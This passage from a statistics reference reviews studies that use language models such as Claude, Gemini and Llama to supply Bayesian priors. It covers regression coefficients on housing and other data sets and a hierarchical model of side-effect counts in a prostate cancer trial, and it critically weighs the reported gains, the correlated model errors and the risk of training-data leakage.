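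| California house prices, simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| New York home sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 1.673 | 1.898 |

On the simulated California data, the language model's prior cut the error by 3.2 per cent with 20 observations. With 35 or more, it was no better than a weak prior that gives every coefficient a standard normal distribution. The input data had a realistic structure, and Zou and Liu set the true coefficients close to those of the real California data. The real data appear in many tutorials, so Claude could have remembered roughly what the coefficients should be.

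The model's training data could not have included the 1,434 New York sales, which were recorded in May and June 2026, after that data ended. The prior still reduced the error by 5.8 per cent with 20 observations and by 2.2 per cent with 50, and there was no gain with 100. The model may have recalled how size and location usually affect house prices, but a human expert would rely on the same kind of knowledge, so a forecaster has no reason to object.

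On the real California housing data, the language model's prior raised the error by 25 per cent with 20 observations, because of a few extreme test cases. For test cases within the range of the training data, it had the lowest error of all the priors compared. Whether the prior is worth using therefore depends on how much a forecaster cares about unusual houses.

When Zou and Liu hid the names of the inputs, Claude returned the standard normal prior every time, so its contribution came entirely from what it associates with the names. They also tested Gemini on data generated from three physical and economic formulas that it was not shown. It got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but the magnitudes were inaccurate. With 20 observations, the prior reduced the error by 5.4 and 7.2 per cent on two of these problems and made no difference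 on the third.

The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. Errors had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions, and the two companies' models. At a correlation of 0.95, 20 human experts would provide only about as much information as 1.05 independent experts. Treating the models' answers as independent evidence would therefore make the prior far too narrow.

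Much of the shared error arises because the models tend to describe how an input relates to the outcome on its own, while a regression needs its effect with the other inputs held fixed. For example, homes with more rooms usually sell for more, mostly because they are larger, so an extra room may add little once the regression includes floor area. Explaining the distinction to the models did not fix the problem.

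The models' 95 per cent intervals were also unreliable, containing between 10 and 100 per cent of the true coefficients depending on the data set. As in the European survey, the centre of the distribution was more useful than its width.

The broadest test covered 18 further data sets, which Zou and Liu selected by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 observations, the language model's prior clearly reduced the error on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, and made little difference on eight. On the other four it raised the error by 8.8 to 57 per cent. Even on the most favourable reading of these ranges, the error rose on average. Two of the four bad cases were synthetic data whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated, a mismatch that a careful user might notice. In a third, two inputs almost determined the outcome, so fitting the data required very large coefficients.

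Two precautions limited the damage. When Zou and Liu used the data to choose the width of the prior, the harm in the third case fell from 17.5 to 4.3 per cent. A robust mixture of the language model's prior and a weak one, described in the previous section, was never more than 7.5 per cent worse than the best choice in hindsight. Anyone who uses a language model's prior should adopt one of these precautions. Newer models may give better answers, but they could still tend to describe each input on its own.

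### A larger claim from a clinical trial

Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, report stronger results for a hierarchical model, the type this reference is mainly about. Their data are counts of side effects in 468 patients at 125 sites, from the control arm of a prostate cancer trial. Each site has its own rate of side effects:

yᵢⱼ ~ Poisson(λⱼ)  and  λⱼ ~ Gamma(α, β)

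where yᵢⱼ is the count for patient i at site j. The site rates λⱼ are the latent layer, and α and β are the hyperparameters. Arai and colleagues asked two language models, Llama 3.3 and the medical model MedGemma, for priors on α and β. The baseline was a broad prior from earlier published work on the same data. They scored forecasts for patients at sites left out of the fit.

The best language-model prior had an average log score of −3.842 per patient, compared with −3.963 for the baseline. The scores varied widely between the five groups of held-out sites, with standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.46. Of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and randomness setting, five did better than the baseline, one tied and six did worse, although Arai and colleagues write that all the language-model priors beat it. Picking the best of the 12 on the same data exaggerates its advantage.

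The claim that the prior reduces the number of patients needed is weaker still. With 80 per cent of the training data, the chosen prior scored −4.093, slightly better than the baseline's −4.103 with all of it. Arai and colleagues take this to mean 66 fewer patients. But the difference of 0.01 is small compared with a standard deviation of more than 0.1 across 20 repetitions, and they report no baseline score for the smaller sample. The language-model prior scored almost the same with 80 and 100 per cent of the data, so the baseline might also have done as well with 80 per cent.

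The prior probably hardly matters here, because each fit used about 100 sites, twice the fifty regions for which every reasonable prior gave nearly the same forecast. In one setting Llama gave the same answer every time, and its score matched the baseline's to three decimal places. The apparent gains in other settings may be simulation noise. Arai and colleagues estimated the scores from random draws of λ, which is unreliable for patients with extreme counts, and the highest count was 140. Calculating the probability of each count exactly from the negative binomial distribution, given α and β, would remove this source of noise.

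The language model's training data may also have included the trial data. These are available online, a 2021 paper analysed them with the same statistical model, and Arai and colleagues did not test for leakage. Leakage is unlikely to explain their best result, because that came from a prompt that mentioned neither the disease nor the trial. Prompts that specified the control arms of prostate cancer trials should have made any memorised data easier to retrieve, but they did no better overall. A more convincing test would compare both priors at every sample size, using trials with few sites and with results released after the language model's training cutoff.
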